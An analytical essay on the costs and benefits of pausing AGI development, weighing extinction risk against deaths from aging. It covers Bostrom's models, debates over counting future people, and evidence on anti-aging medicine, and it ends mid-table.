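Faster growth could make humanity safer. In a 2020 draft, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that we may live in a "time of perils," when humanity can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that. In his view, faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through this period sooner. He added that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research yields less and less.

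Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk every year that countries keep them. If a society passes through each dangerous level of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each and faces half the total state risk. A world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

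Wealth also affects the risk, because a planner makes few sacrifices for safety while people are poor and large ones once they are rich. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve," after a similar pattern in pollution. In their main model, the risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy. Their simulation uses γ = 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year. In it, humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

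Launching AGI looks more like a transition risk. Hurrying doesn't change the total risk if each new technology is equally dangerous however quickly people reach it, but raises it if researchers could make the technology safer with more time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves as years pass while technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. They also say that their case for acceleration applies to technology as a whole, not to one dangerous field moving ahead of the rest, so it gives little support to hurrying AGI in particular.

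In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize models that assume no risk when technology stops advancing. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is an argument against halting all technological progress, but a government could accept it and still pause AGI while medicine and other research continued.

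Even the argument for growth in general assumes that richer societies will choose more safety. Carl Shulman objects, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and may keep doing so however rich they become. Recent models of the race to AGI support his concern. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more competitors, the companies put a larger share into speed, and beyond a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

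In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors are under pressure to deploy AGI first, and those most worried about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. A planner doesn't face this pressure and considers the ruin of both competitors before deploying. Jones's limits apply to a planner who can decline to launch AGI and know that nobody else will launch it.

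## Do possible future people count?

With a 20% starting risk, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of about 11 years even with the real death rate, while Binder's gives 29. Most of the difference comes from whose lives each model counts.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so losing them is a loss even if it harms nobody living. Extinction would then mean losing everyone who would have been born later as well as everyone now alive, and the loss of future people could be far larger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and wants AI to slow down, concedes that the case for slowing would be much weaker if future people didn't matter.

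### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known impersonal argument, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins with the cost of delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second's delay in settling it would lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives. The figure is much higher if simulated people count. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

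Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to move as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He writes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth "a delay of over 10 million years."

To see where this comes from, suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. One percent of it is ten million years. The number of people around each star doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. A one-year pause loses a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. Under the crude count of deaths among people now alive, the reduction in risk would have to be 7.6 million times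 as large.

In the paper's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the loss caused by delay. Other writers often use the phrase for the loss caused by extinction, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, so an appeal to it is usually an argument for caution.

Bostrom says the conclusion doesn't require strict utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. It also follows from other views that add up the value of lives without giving each life less weight because there are many or because it comes later. He thinks it would still hold with some discounting of later lives, but a constant yearly rate changes it completely. At 1% a year, postponing the whole future by a year loses about 1% of its value, however many stars it includes. A year's delay would then have to cut the risk by nearly one percentage point to be worthwhile, about as much as on the crude count.

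If future lives are not discounted, the argument implies that people alive today should accept great sacrifices. A 130-year halt would outlast almost everyone now alive, yet it would be justified if it lowered existential risk by little more than one in ten million. Many people who care about future generations would reject such a halt. They must either give those generations limited weight or think we owe something special to people who already exist.

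### What the 2003 paper says about the living

Some readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper wondered why he was now emphasizing people alive today, but he had already considered existing people in 2003. He wrote that if none of them would live to benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life. A utilitarian who counted only existing people would then see preventing extinction as very important, but would have to weigh it against reducing poverty and disease.

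But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough such as halting aging in our lifetime below about 1%. If extra years and greater mental powers don't lose their value as people get more of them, even a 1% chance of such a life could be enormously valuable. People now alive would then have much more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the breakthrough. Someone who cared only about them would have to weigh those two dangers against each other, and the 2026 models are attempts to do this with numbers.

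The phrase "people who will exist anyway" covers fewer people than it seems to. A pause would change people's lives enough to change when they conceive, and conceiving at a different time usually means a different sperm or egg, and so a different child. Hardly anyone born decades from now would therefore exist both with a pause and without one. On a strict person-affecting view, the interests of people born that late give us almost no reason to choose either course.

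Few people reason so strictly. Many think that preventing a birth is very different from killing a child after she is born. They might count everyone who will be alive when AGI is launched, including children not yet conceived, but not later generations. This middle position counts more people than Bostrom's 2026 models do, but gives extinction far less weight than *Astronomical Waste* does.

### If AI took our place

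Barnett, who calculated that a ten-year pause could cause more deaths than it prevented, objects to the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* even on the assumption that all future people count. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave no one to build a civilization, but an AI that wiped out humanity might settle the galaxy itself, and its successors might have lives worth living. For a utilitarian who values well-being equally in any species or material, the loss would then be much smaller than *Astronomical Waste* implies. Barnett compares AI replacing humanity to one generation replacing another.

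He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But those people would also gain from better medicine, and he thinks rapid progress is in their interest if the extinction risk is low, such as below 15%. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He accepts that further premises could support a utilitarian case for delay, but says its supporters rarely defend them.

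One such premise is that the AIs wouldn't have conscious experiences. If they didn't, a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. Barnett answers that many advocates of delay are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. Functionalism makes conscious AI possible, but it doesn't imply that an AI pursuing some arbitrary goal would make conscious successors, because unconscious machines might serve the goal just as well.

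Conscious successors might also have bad lives. An AI indifferent to human welfare could also be indifferent to the welfare of the systems it created, and might let them suffer if that made them more useful. Generational replacement is a poor comparison because human parents usually spend years trying to make their children happy.

Other critics say that we have reason to want more than well-being. People value friendship, art, humor and much else that they can't fully list, and an AI formed differently might care about none of these. Barnett asks whose values these are, since people disagree too. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary it sounds to favor them. But North Americans share most of what they care about with people elsewhere, and an AI might share far less.

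Barnett's fallback argument is that AI civilization could be better or worse than ours, so we should suspend judgment. But the far future still affects the calculation. Suppose a year's pause lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and the future lasts a billion years. On the impersonal view, the pause is worth the lost year unless the AI future would on average be at least 99.9999% as good as the human one. If the AI future would be noticeably better, the same reasoning implies that we should hurry toward the takeover. The interests of people alive today would decide the question only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in value.

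We also have a reason to prefer human control while we are unsure whether AI successors would live better lives than ours. People could create those successors later if they became convinced, but they couldn't undo a bad replacement if they were extinct. Barnett could reply that people might never be willing to step aside, but they wouldn't have to, since there could be room for both humans and AIs.

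An AI could also take over without killing everyone. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and on his assumptions the tolerable probability of misalignment is "plausibly as high as 100%." That makes sense only if all that matters is how long and how well existing people live. They might be better off if an AI kept them healthy for centuries but permanently took control of everything else, yet on an impersonal view almost the whole future could still be lost.

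### The argument under Bostrom's paper

The LessWrong version of the 2026 paper prompted a long dispute about counting only existing people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model leaves out things even existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. In terms of the surgery analogy, he said, the model leaves out the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. He also expected people to quote the calculations in favor of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind them.

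Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyze the options, and that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. On children, he repeated that people's concern for their parents is a reason on the other side. But he conceded that a wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

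Habryka was harsher, comparing the paper's premise to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and are indifferent to killing other people. He called that outlook "deeply sociopathic." He later explained that he meant the version of the person-affecting view that counts only the welfare of people now alive. He also complained that the paper states some conclusions without the condition they depend on. Its concluding section calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds if only existing people matter.

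Bostrom pointed out that the title includes the words "for Existing People." Habryka answered that existing people care about the future, so their interests aren't the same as the person-affecting calculation. He asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was confident they would call it a catastrophe, although on a person-affecting view that counts only welfare, nothing much would have gone wrong.

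Bostrom thought government policy was closer to benefiting current citizens than to benefiting all possible people equally. Governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, and they leave debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that governments don't care about present and future people equally, but said that was very different from not caring whether there are any future people.

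It is unfair to call a view "sociopathic" when it gives a stranger's life as much weight as one's own. But Habryka is right that hardly anyone is indifferent to the end of humanity, and the infertility example is hard for a defender of the pure view to explain away. Another commenter suggested counting living people's goals as well as their welfare, which avoids some of this difficulty. If most of them want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that wish in addition to killing them. How much this matters depends on how strong the wish is compared with their wish to go on living.

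Bostrom defended the narrow view as one voice in a "moral parliament," an imagined assembly where each ethical theory has seats in proportion to how plausible we find it. He noted that his earlier papers had worked out the impersonal side in the same way. A parliament might well agree on a longer wait, because the person-affecting members would lose surprisingly little by waiting. The commenter who had recalculated the waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy also did so for people willing to give up half. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table then rose to at least 28 years, but people facing a starting risk of 20% or less could still expect more than 550 years of life.

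### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Another commenter doubted that the public cares strongly about humanity's future, and cited experiments by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. They questioned about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and a catastrophe that killed everyone. The researchers counted someone as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought going from 80% dead to 100% dead was worse than going from none dead to 80%.

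When researchers asked without further explanation, fewer than a quarter of participants found extinction uniquely bad. More did when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, or when the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences. Most did when survival would have led to a very good future.

The basic answer implies a rough weight for future generations. The first catastrophe kills 80% of people, and making it total kills the other 20% and prevents all later births. If the second step is no worse than the first, those later generations can count for no more than 60% of the people now alive. If we take their answers at face value, most participants were therefore much closer to a person-affecting view than to *Astronomical Waste*. But they may have been thinking only about the deaths, since many answers changed when the question drew attention to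 the future. In the infertility version of the experiment, some of the public, but not a majority, also gave answers that support Habryka's guess about politicians.

Evidence from behavior is even harder to interpret. The commenter who cited the experiments also pointed to falling birth rates and people's focus on the near future, but someone who has no children may still want other people to have them. In a separate debate, Barnett made a similar argument, citing how little governments spend on existential risk. An opponent replied that they also spend little on aging research. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine, including campaigns against smoking, slows the damage of aging even though it isn't labeled aging research. This is a good answer, but governments also protect humanity's future when they reduce the risk of war or pandemics, even if they don't classify that work as existential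 risk reduction.

### How much risk people would trade for a year

We can state these disagreements as an exchange rate, meaning how many percentage points a year's delay must cut from the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the rate is about 1 point (the crude count's 0.76, rounded up). Barnett thinks the ordinary moral view is closer to 1 point than to 0.1.

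His opponent in that debate puts the ordinary view at about 0.1%. He thinks most people find death after a long, healthy life much less bad than death in youth. He therefore starts from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halves it to allow for people's greater concern for children. This calculation gives less weight to most deaths during a delay because they happen in old age, and future generations hardly enter into it.

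His own rate is much lower. If deaths were the only cost of waiting, he would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.002 points, mostly because he cares about the long-term future. He raises this to 0.1 because delay has other risks. He guesses that each year brings about a 1% chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that could leave AI development to less careful people. Someone else could therefore choose 0.1 for different reasons and, unlike him, not change the figure if the world became more stable.

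Another participant thought no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% extinction risk to get AGI a year earlier, and guessed that society's limit was about 0.01%. The table compares these rates, assuming that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Developers should therefore launch once a tenth of the remaining risk is less than the reduction required to justify another year's delay. The weights assume that every death during the delay counts equally.

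| Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay | Badness of extinction compared with the deaths of everyone now alive | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About the same | 10% | 7 years |
| 0.1 points | 8 times as bad | 1% | 28 years |
| 0.01 points | 76 times as bad | 0.1% | 50 years |
| 0.002 points | 380 times as bad | 0.02% | 66 years |
| One in a billion (*Astronomical Waste*, with a billion-year future) | 7.6 million times as bad | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

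Each tenfold increase in the weight of extinction adds about 22 years to the wait. Even the person who chose 0.002 points is far from the bottom row, so someone can care a great deal about future generations without accepting the ten-million-year trade. The longest waits also depend on nothing else threatening humanity in the meantime. With Binder's background risk of 0.1% a year, the wait would end after 29 years even on the impersonal view.

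For the first seven years, the answer is the same at all five rates. Barnett's opponent reached a similar conclusion from his own estimates. He expected research to lower the risk so quickly that about ten years of delay would probably be justified even at 1 point a year, and he thought there was only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much as that rate justified. For him, the moral dispute affects how long a pause should last more than whether to begin one. For someone who thinks the risk is already low or that research would barely reduce it, the dispute also affects whether to begin.

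Habryka has argued that the 1-point rate would be disastrous as a standing policy. If humanity took a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress, its chance of surviving a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation is right if the gamble repeats, but taking it once, to end aging a year sooner, leaves humanity a 99% chance of surviving it.

Defeating aging would also make later extinction risks harder to justify. Only about 0.07% of people would die each year, so the same reasoning would justify a risk of at most 0.07% to speed up another lifesaving technology by a year. Even if people took that risk every year, humanity would have a 93% chance of surviving a century.

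Habryka's objection is much stronger if the cure doesn't come. The death rate would then be unchanged, and the same rule would permit another gamble on each new system. Ten launches with a 1% risk each would carry a total risk of nearly 10%. Someone who accepts 1 percentage point of risk for a year's progress therefore has to count the risk of every launch it takes to reach the cure.

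## Would advanced AI defeat aging, and could medicine do it without AGI?

AGI would be worth far more to people now alive if it ended aging than if it only cured some diseases, because from early adulthood a person's chance of dying within the year doubles about every eight years. In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) gives a slightly steeper rise of about 10% per year of age, or a doubling in just over seven years.

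### Why curing cancer adds so little

Suppose a treatment removes a fraction f of the risk of death at every age. Anyone who takes it then has the same risk as an untreated person who is s years younger, where

s = 8 × log₂[1/(1 − f)]

Cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, so curing all of it would add 8 × log₂(1.2), or about 2.1 years, to the average life. In a rich country, where the share is closer to one in four, it would add about 3.3 years. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old, and someone saved from it at 80 soon faces a high risk of dying from heart disease, stroke or dementia. Even medicine that prevented nine in ten deaths at every age would add only about 27 years.

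Stopping the yearly rise in risk would do much more, at least for the young. The table assumes a 0.07% risk at age 25 that doubles every eight years.

| Age at treatment | Average years left without treatment | Average years left if the risk stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 1,400 |
| 45 | 31 | 250 |
| 65 | 15 | 45 |
| 85 | 5 | 8 |

An 85-year-old would gain only about three years from a treatment that stopped aging. Old people have the least time to wait for a cure, and they would need one that reverses aging to get the 1,400 years that everyone gets in Bostrom's models. Reversing aging is probably harder than stopping it.

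Medicine might also defeat aging in stages. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which death rates at each age fall so fast that people's remaining life expectancy grows as time passes. On de Grey's figures, death rates would have to fall by about 10% a year, so that a 61-year-old next year faced no more risk than a 60-year-old does now. He thinks a first generation of therapies that added 30% to healthy life would give people another 20 years to develop better ones. Escape velocity would require life expectancy to rise by about ten years per decade. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that it was rising by about two and a half years per decade in some of the longest-lived places in 1990.

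In 2004, de Grey thought effective rejuvenation therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take a century. He was more hopeful about mice, and wrote that with about $100 million a year, researchers would probably learn within ten years how to triple the remaining lifespan of healthy mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life. Researchers had not achieved this in mice by 2014.

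### Amodei's compressed century

In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. A few people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei wants AI to do a biologist's whole job,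 including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them. It could then produce new data as well as analyze old data.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Scientists who make one big discovery attract money and talented colleagues, which helps them make the next. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have been one of many leads, most of them worthless. It also takes time to turn a new tool into a treatment. Regulators first approved a CRISPR therapy in 2023, eleven years after researchers showed they could aim the tool at chosen DNA.

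Amodei himself lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Biological data are often too poor to isolate a cause, and the body is so complicated that it is hard to change one part predictably. Clinical trials, regulation and people's reluctance to change their habits then cause further delays. Because of these limits, he expects a speedup of about ten times and is very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

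He expects AI to cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to 150. After that, people might reach escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. The lifespan forecast is much bolder than the others. By the formula above, a 95% fall in cancer deaths would add about two years. For 25-year-olds to reach 150 on average, medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every age by more than 99.8%, or slow aging so much that the risk doubled every 28 years instead of every eight.

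Amodei calls doubling the human lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. He acknowledges that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths and that slowing aging would take different treatments. If so, the old trend is weak evidence of when those treatments will arrive. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. This shows that animal lifespans can change, although the turtles' long lifespan evolved over millions of years.

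Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, made a similar claim on the American television program *60 Minutes* in April 2025. He said AI might end disease within about a decade. That would amount to defeating aging if "disease" included the frailty and organ failure of old age. Ending only the diseases that doctors now treat one by one would give people extra years or decades, but not centuries.

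### The slowdown in life expectancy

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues were much gloomier in 2024. They judged radical life extension implausible this century "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed." They had studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States and eight of the places where people live longest, including Japan, Switzerland and Hong Kong. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, and that gains slowed over the period.

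That condition matters because Amodei's forecast assumes that AI will find a way to slow aging. William Mair, who studies the biology of aging, points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that nobody used treatments designed to slow aging during those three decades. He agrees that maximum lifespan didn't change, but says we can't infer from old data whether new treatments could extend it. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting ordinary medicine to produce very long lives, but weak evidence about what new kinds of treatment could do.

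Later forecasts also point to a slowdown. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. Life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that rate, people born there in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts give gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none of the generations studied is forecast to reach an average of 100.

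More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five. So few young children now die in these countries that preventing the remaining deaths would add little. The slowdown remains even when Andrade and colleagues assume death rates will fall twice as fast as forecast.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* is more hopeful. It reports that life expectancy is still rising in leading regions of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, it adds, many people thought progress was nearly exhausted, until better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. This is a good reason to distrust claims about a fixed limit. But by the formula above, halving deaths at every age would add eight years, so even several such breakthroughs wouldn't defeat aging.

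Biologists also disagree about how many things would have to be fixed. Mair thinks that failing metabolism may link Alzheimer's disease, cancer, heart disease and diabetes, in which case one kind of treatment might delay them all. De Grey's plan is to repair seven kinds of damage. An influential 2023 review by Carlos López-Otín and colleagues lists twelve "hallmarks of aging," including damaged DNA, worn-out stem cells and chronic inflammation, many of which worsen one another. Evolution gives some reason to expect many causes. Few wild animals live long enough to die of old age, so natural selection has done little to stop any particular part from failing late in life.

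If aging has many causes, AI could be more useful because it could work on all of them at once. But the treatments would also have to work together, and fixing eleven of twelve causes might add little to lifespan if the last one still killed people at about the same age.

### What works in mice and what works in people

Several treatments make mice live longer, but none has yet been shown to do so in people. Most human trials measure something other than lifespan, such as muscle mass or blood markers.

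Rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients, has the best record in animals. In a 2009 study by three American laboratories, mice that started taking it at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to a 60-year-old person, lived longer. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. The largest placebo-controlled test of rapamycin for healthy aging in people so far is the PEARL trial, published in 2025. A little over 100 people aged 50 to 85 took a low weekly dose, a higher one or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. Those results are encouraging, but the trial measured many outcomes, and some would improve by chance.

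Senolytics are drugs meant to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In mice, clearing these cells improves health and can lengthen life. In a 2024 trial of 60 women past menopause, some took a pair of senolytic drugs intermittently for 20 weeks and the others received no treatment. The drugs did not significantly slow bone breakdown, which was the trial's main goal. An earlier senolytic from UNITY Biotechnology failed to relieve pain in arthritic knees.

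Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. Biologists can turn an adult cell into a stem cell by switching on four genes. Switching some of them on briefly seems to restore youthful features while the cell keeps its type, such as skin or nerve, though leaving them on too long can cause tumors. In a small study published in 2024, very old mice that received three of the genes lived for a median of about 18 more weeks, against nine for untreated mice. That doubled their remaining life, but the gain in weeks was small because the mice were already near death.

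In January 2026, American regulators cleared the first human trial of this method, a gene therapy from Life Biosciences for two optic nerve diseases. Doctors inject the therapy into the eye, and patients take an antibiotic that switches the genes on. The trial mainly tests safety. If the therapy also improved sight, that would show that reprogramming can repair one human tissue, but not that it makes anyone live longer.

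Treatments that extend life in mice may also do less for people. Restricting calories lengthens the lives of mice, and some researchers hope that drugs with the same effect could add 20% to human life. De Grey argues that long-lived species probably gain about the same number of extra years as short-lived ones, not the same percentage. He thinks this is because a mouse might need to live an extra year to survive a famine, and a person would need no more than that. If he is right, a drug that adds a third to a mouse's life might add only about a year to a person's.

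Besides lengthening life, slowing aging would make people of any given age less likely to have an age-related illness, as *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of slowing aging, points out. A treatment could therefore be very valuable even if it never helped anyone live to nearly 150.

### From AGI to fewer deaths

After AGI arrived, researchers would still have to find treatments for aging, test them and get them to billions of people, so it wouldn't save anyone from aging immediately.

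Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. He expects an AI-designed drug that works very well to take about a year, though he also expects a few attempts before one succeeds. A calculation for 70-year-olds supports his view for drugs that reverse aging, but not for drugs that only stop it.

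If a drug stopped aging completely, about 3.4% of treated 70-year-olds would die in a one-year trial, compared with 3.5% of untreated ones. Researchers would need nearly half a million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence. In a five-year trial, about 3,600 would be enough. If the drug instead gave 70-year-olds the death risk of 25-year-olds, about 450 would be enough in a one-year trial.

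Trials could be shorter if researchers had a reliable marker of aging that they could measure within months. Amodei thinks such a marker may be the most important thing the field lacks. It would have to keep predicting survival even after companies began designing drugs to improve people's readings. AI could propose markers quickly, but researchers would still have to follow people for years to confirm that those with better readings live longer.

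Distribution takes time too. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, over half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, yet yearly AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004. If development and testing with AI took three rounds of one to three years each, and distribution then took two to eight years, deaths would fall sharply about 5 to 17 years after AGI. This rough estimate assumes that researchers succeed by the third round.

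Such a lag affects which people lose from a delay much more than it affects how many do. The table shows how much a one-year delay in AGI lowers a person's chance of living to receive the cure, using the same death rates as before.

| Age when AGI would have arrived | If the cure is immediate | If the cure takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.07 points | 0.2 points |
| 45 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
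| 65 | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 85 | 12.4 points | 3.6 points |

If the cure came ten years after AGI, only 13% of 85-year-olds would live to receive it even if nobody delayed AGI, so most of them have little to gain from haste. People in their sixties and seventies would lose more from a delay. A 90-year-old who wants AGI launched soon has to hope for a fast cure as well as a successful launch.

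Some of the later steps needn't wait for AGI. During a pause, governments could test markers of aging, simplify trials and build factories for gene therapies. If work done during a ten-year pause shortened the lag between AGI and a cure from ten years to five, the cure would arrive only five years later than without the pause. This work isn't an argument for a pause, since governments could do it without one, but it would reduce the number of deaths a pause causes.

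### Medical progress during a pause

Most proposals for a pause target general systems and would leave much medical AI alone. Even Yudkowsky and Soares would allow some of it. Existing models could also remain in use under many plans. Badly written rules or a broad ban on large computing centers might still slow medical work.

Specialized AI has already produced a drug with results in patients. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a trial reported in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the placebo group. With about 18 people in each group, the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helped patients live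 longer.

AI has helped with laboratory work on aging as well. In August 2025, OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences announced that a small model trained on proteins had redesigned two of the proteins used in cellular reprogramming. Cells treated with the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells treated with the originals. The companies reported the result themselves, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Retro. Even if other laboratories confirm the result, it comes only from cells in a dish, and stronger reprogramming could raise the risk of tumors.

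Neither example needed AGI. Amodei would reply that such tools speed up only single steps, and that he expects most of the gain to come from a general system that can do everything a biologist does. If he is right, exempting medical tools from a pause would preserve only a small part of the benefit. A pause that allowed such a system to work in biology would preserve more, but that system would closely resemble the AGI the pause was meant to stop.

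Medical progress without AGI would also make waiting safer. The table gives Bostrom's best pauses if the death rate does or does not fall to its post-AGI level before launch. In both cases, Bostrom assumes that AGI is available today and that safety research slows to 5% a year after the initial burst.

| Starting risk | Death rate unchanged, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls, 1.5% discount rate |
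|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

At a 3% discount rate, even nearly eliminating death changes the best pause little unless the starting risk is high, because discounting still favors an early launch. Part of the increase in the last column comes from the lower discount rate rather than the fall in deaths. Bostrom also models the opposite case, in which new dangers double the death rate. The best pause for a 20% risk then falls from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months.

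Bostrom writes that even before a treatment exists, if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. He says people would face less risk of death during that wait than they now face in ten years. This is right if yearly deaths fall by 90%, since five years at the present rate plus a tenth of the other 45 comes to 9.5 years. But if people only age more slowly, they stay at roughly their present yearly risk for all 50 years. On the death rates used above, about 30% of 45-year-olds would then die during the wait, as many as would now die in about 25 years. That is still far better than waiting 50 years without treatment, which hardly any of them would survive.

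A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom runs eight scenarios for the pace of safety research but gives no probability for a breakthrough, which he says could push the launch back considerably. The commenter said that by leaving it out of the main tables, Bostrom treats its chance as close to zero. Bostrom replied that he had added some remarks elsewhere in the discussion, but nothing numerical.

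The objection is fair, but it matters much more for a halt of several decades than for a short pause. Given the trials so far, a cure for aging in the next two or three years is very unlikely, so the omission hardly affects a short pause. If ordinary medicine would defeat aging in 40 years, a halt of any length would add at most about 40 years of deaths, roughly 2.5 billion at the present rate, plus the deaths during whatever time AGI would have saved in getting treatments to people.

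Some people also propose cryonics as a fallback for those who die too soon. Companies cool a body or brain to very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Nobody has revived a person or any other mammal preserved in this way. In 2023, researchers transplanted rat kidneys that they had stored at such temperatures for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked. But success with one small organ is little evidence of whether a brain would keep its memories or function again. If cryonics had a 5% chance of working and everyone used it, the number of lives lost to a delay would fall by 5%.

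### How doubt about the cure changes the cost of delay

The crude count's threshold of 0.76 percentage points for a year's delay assumes that AGI would certainly cure aging. If the chance of a cure is 50%, the delay causes half as many expected deaths, so it would have to lower extinction risk by only 0.38 points.

Counting years of life gives a different answer. If a cure is unlikely, people who die during a delay lose fewer years, but so do people whom AI kills, because neither group was likely to live for centuries. The last column assumes that people live 1,400 more years with a cure and 40 without one.

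| Chance that AGI would bring a cure | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay, counting deaths | Counting years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 points | 0.76 points |
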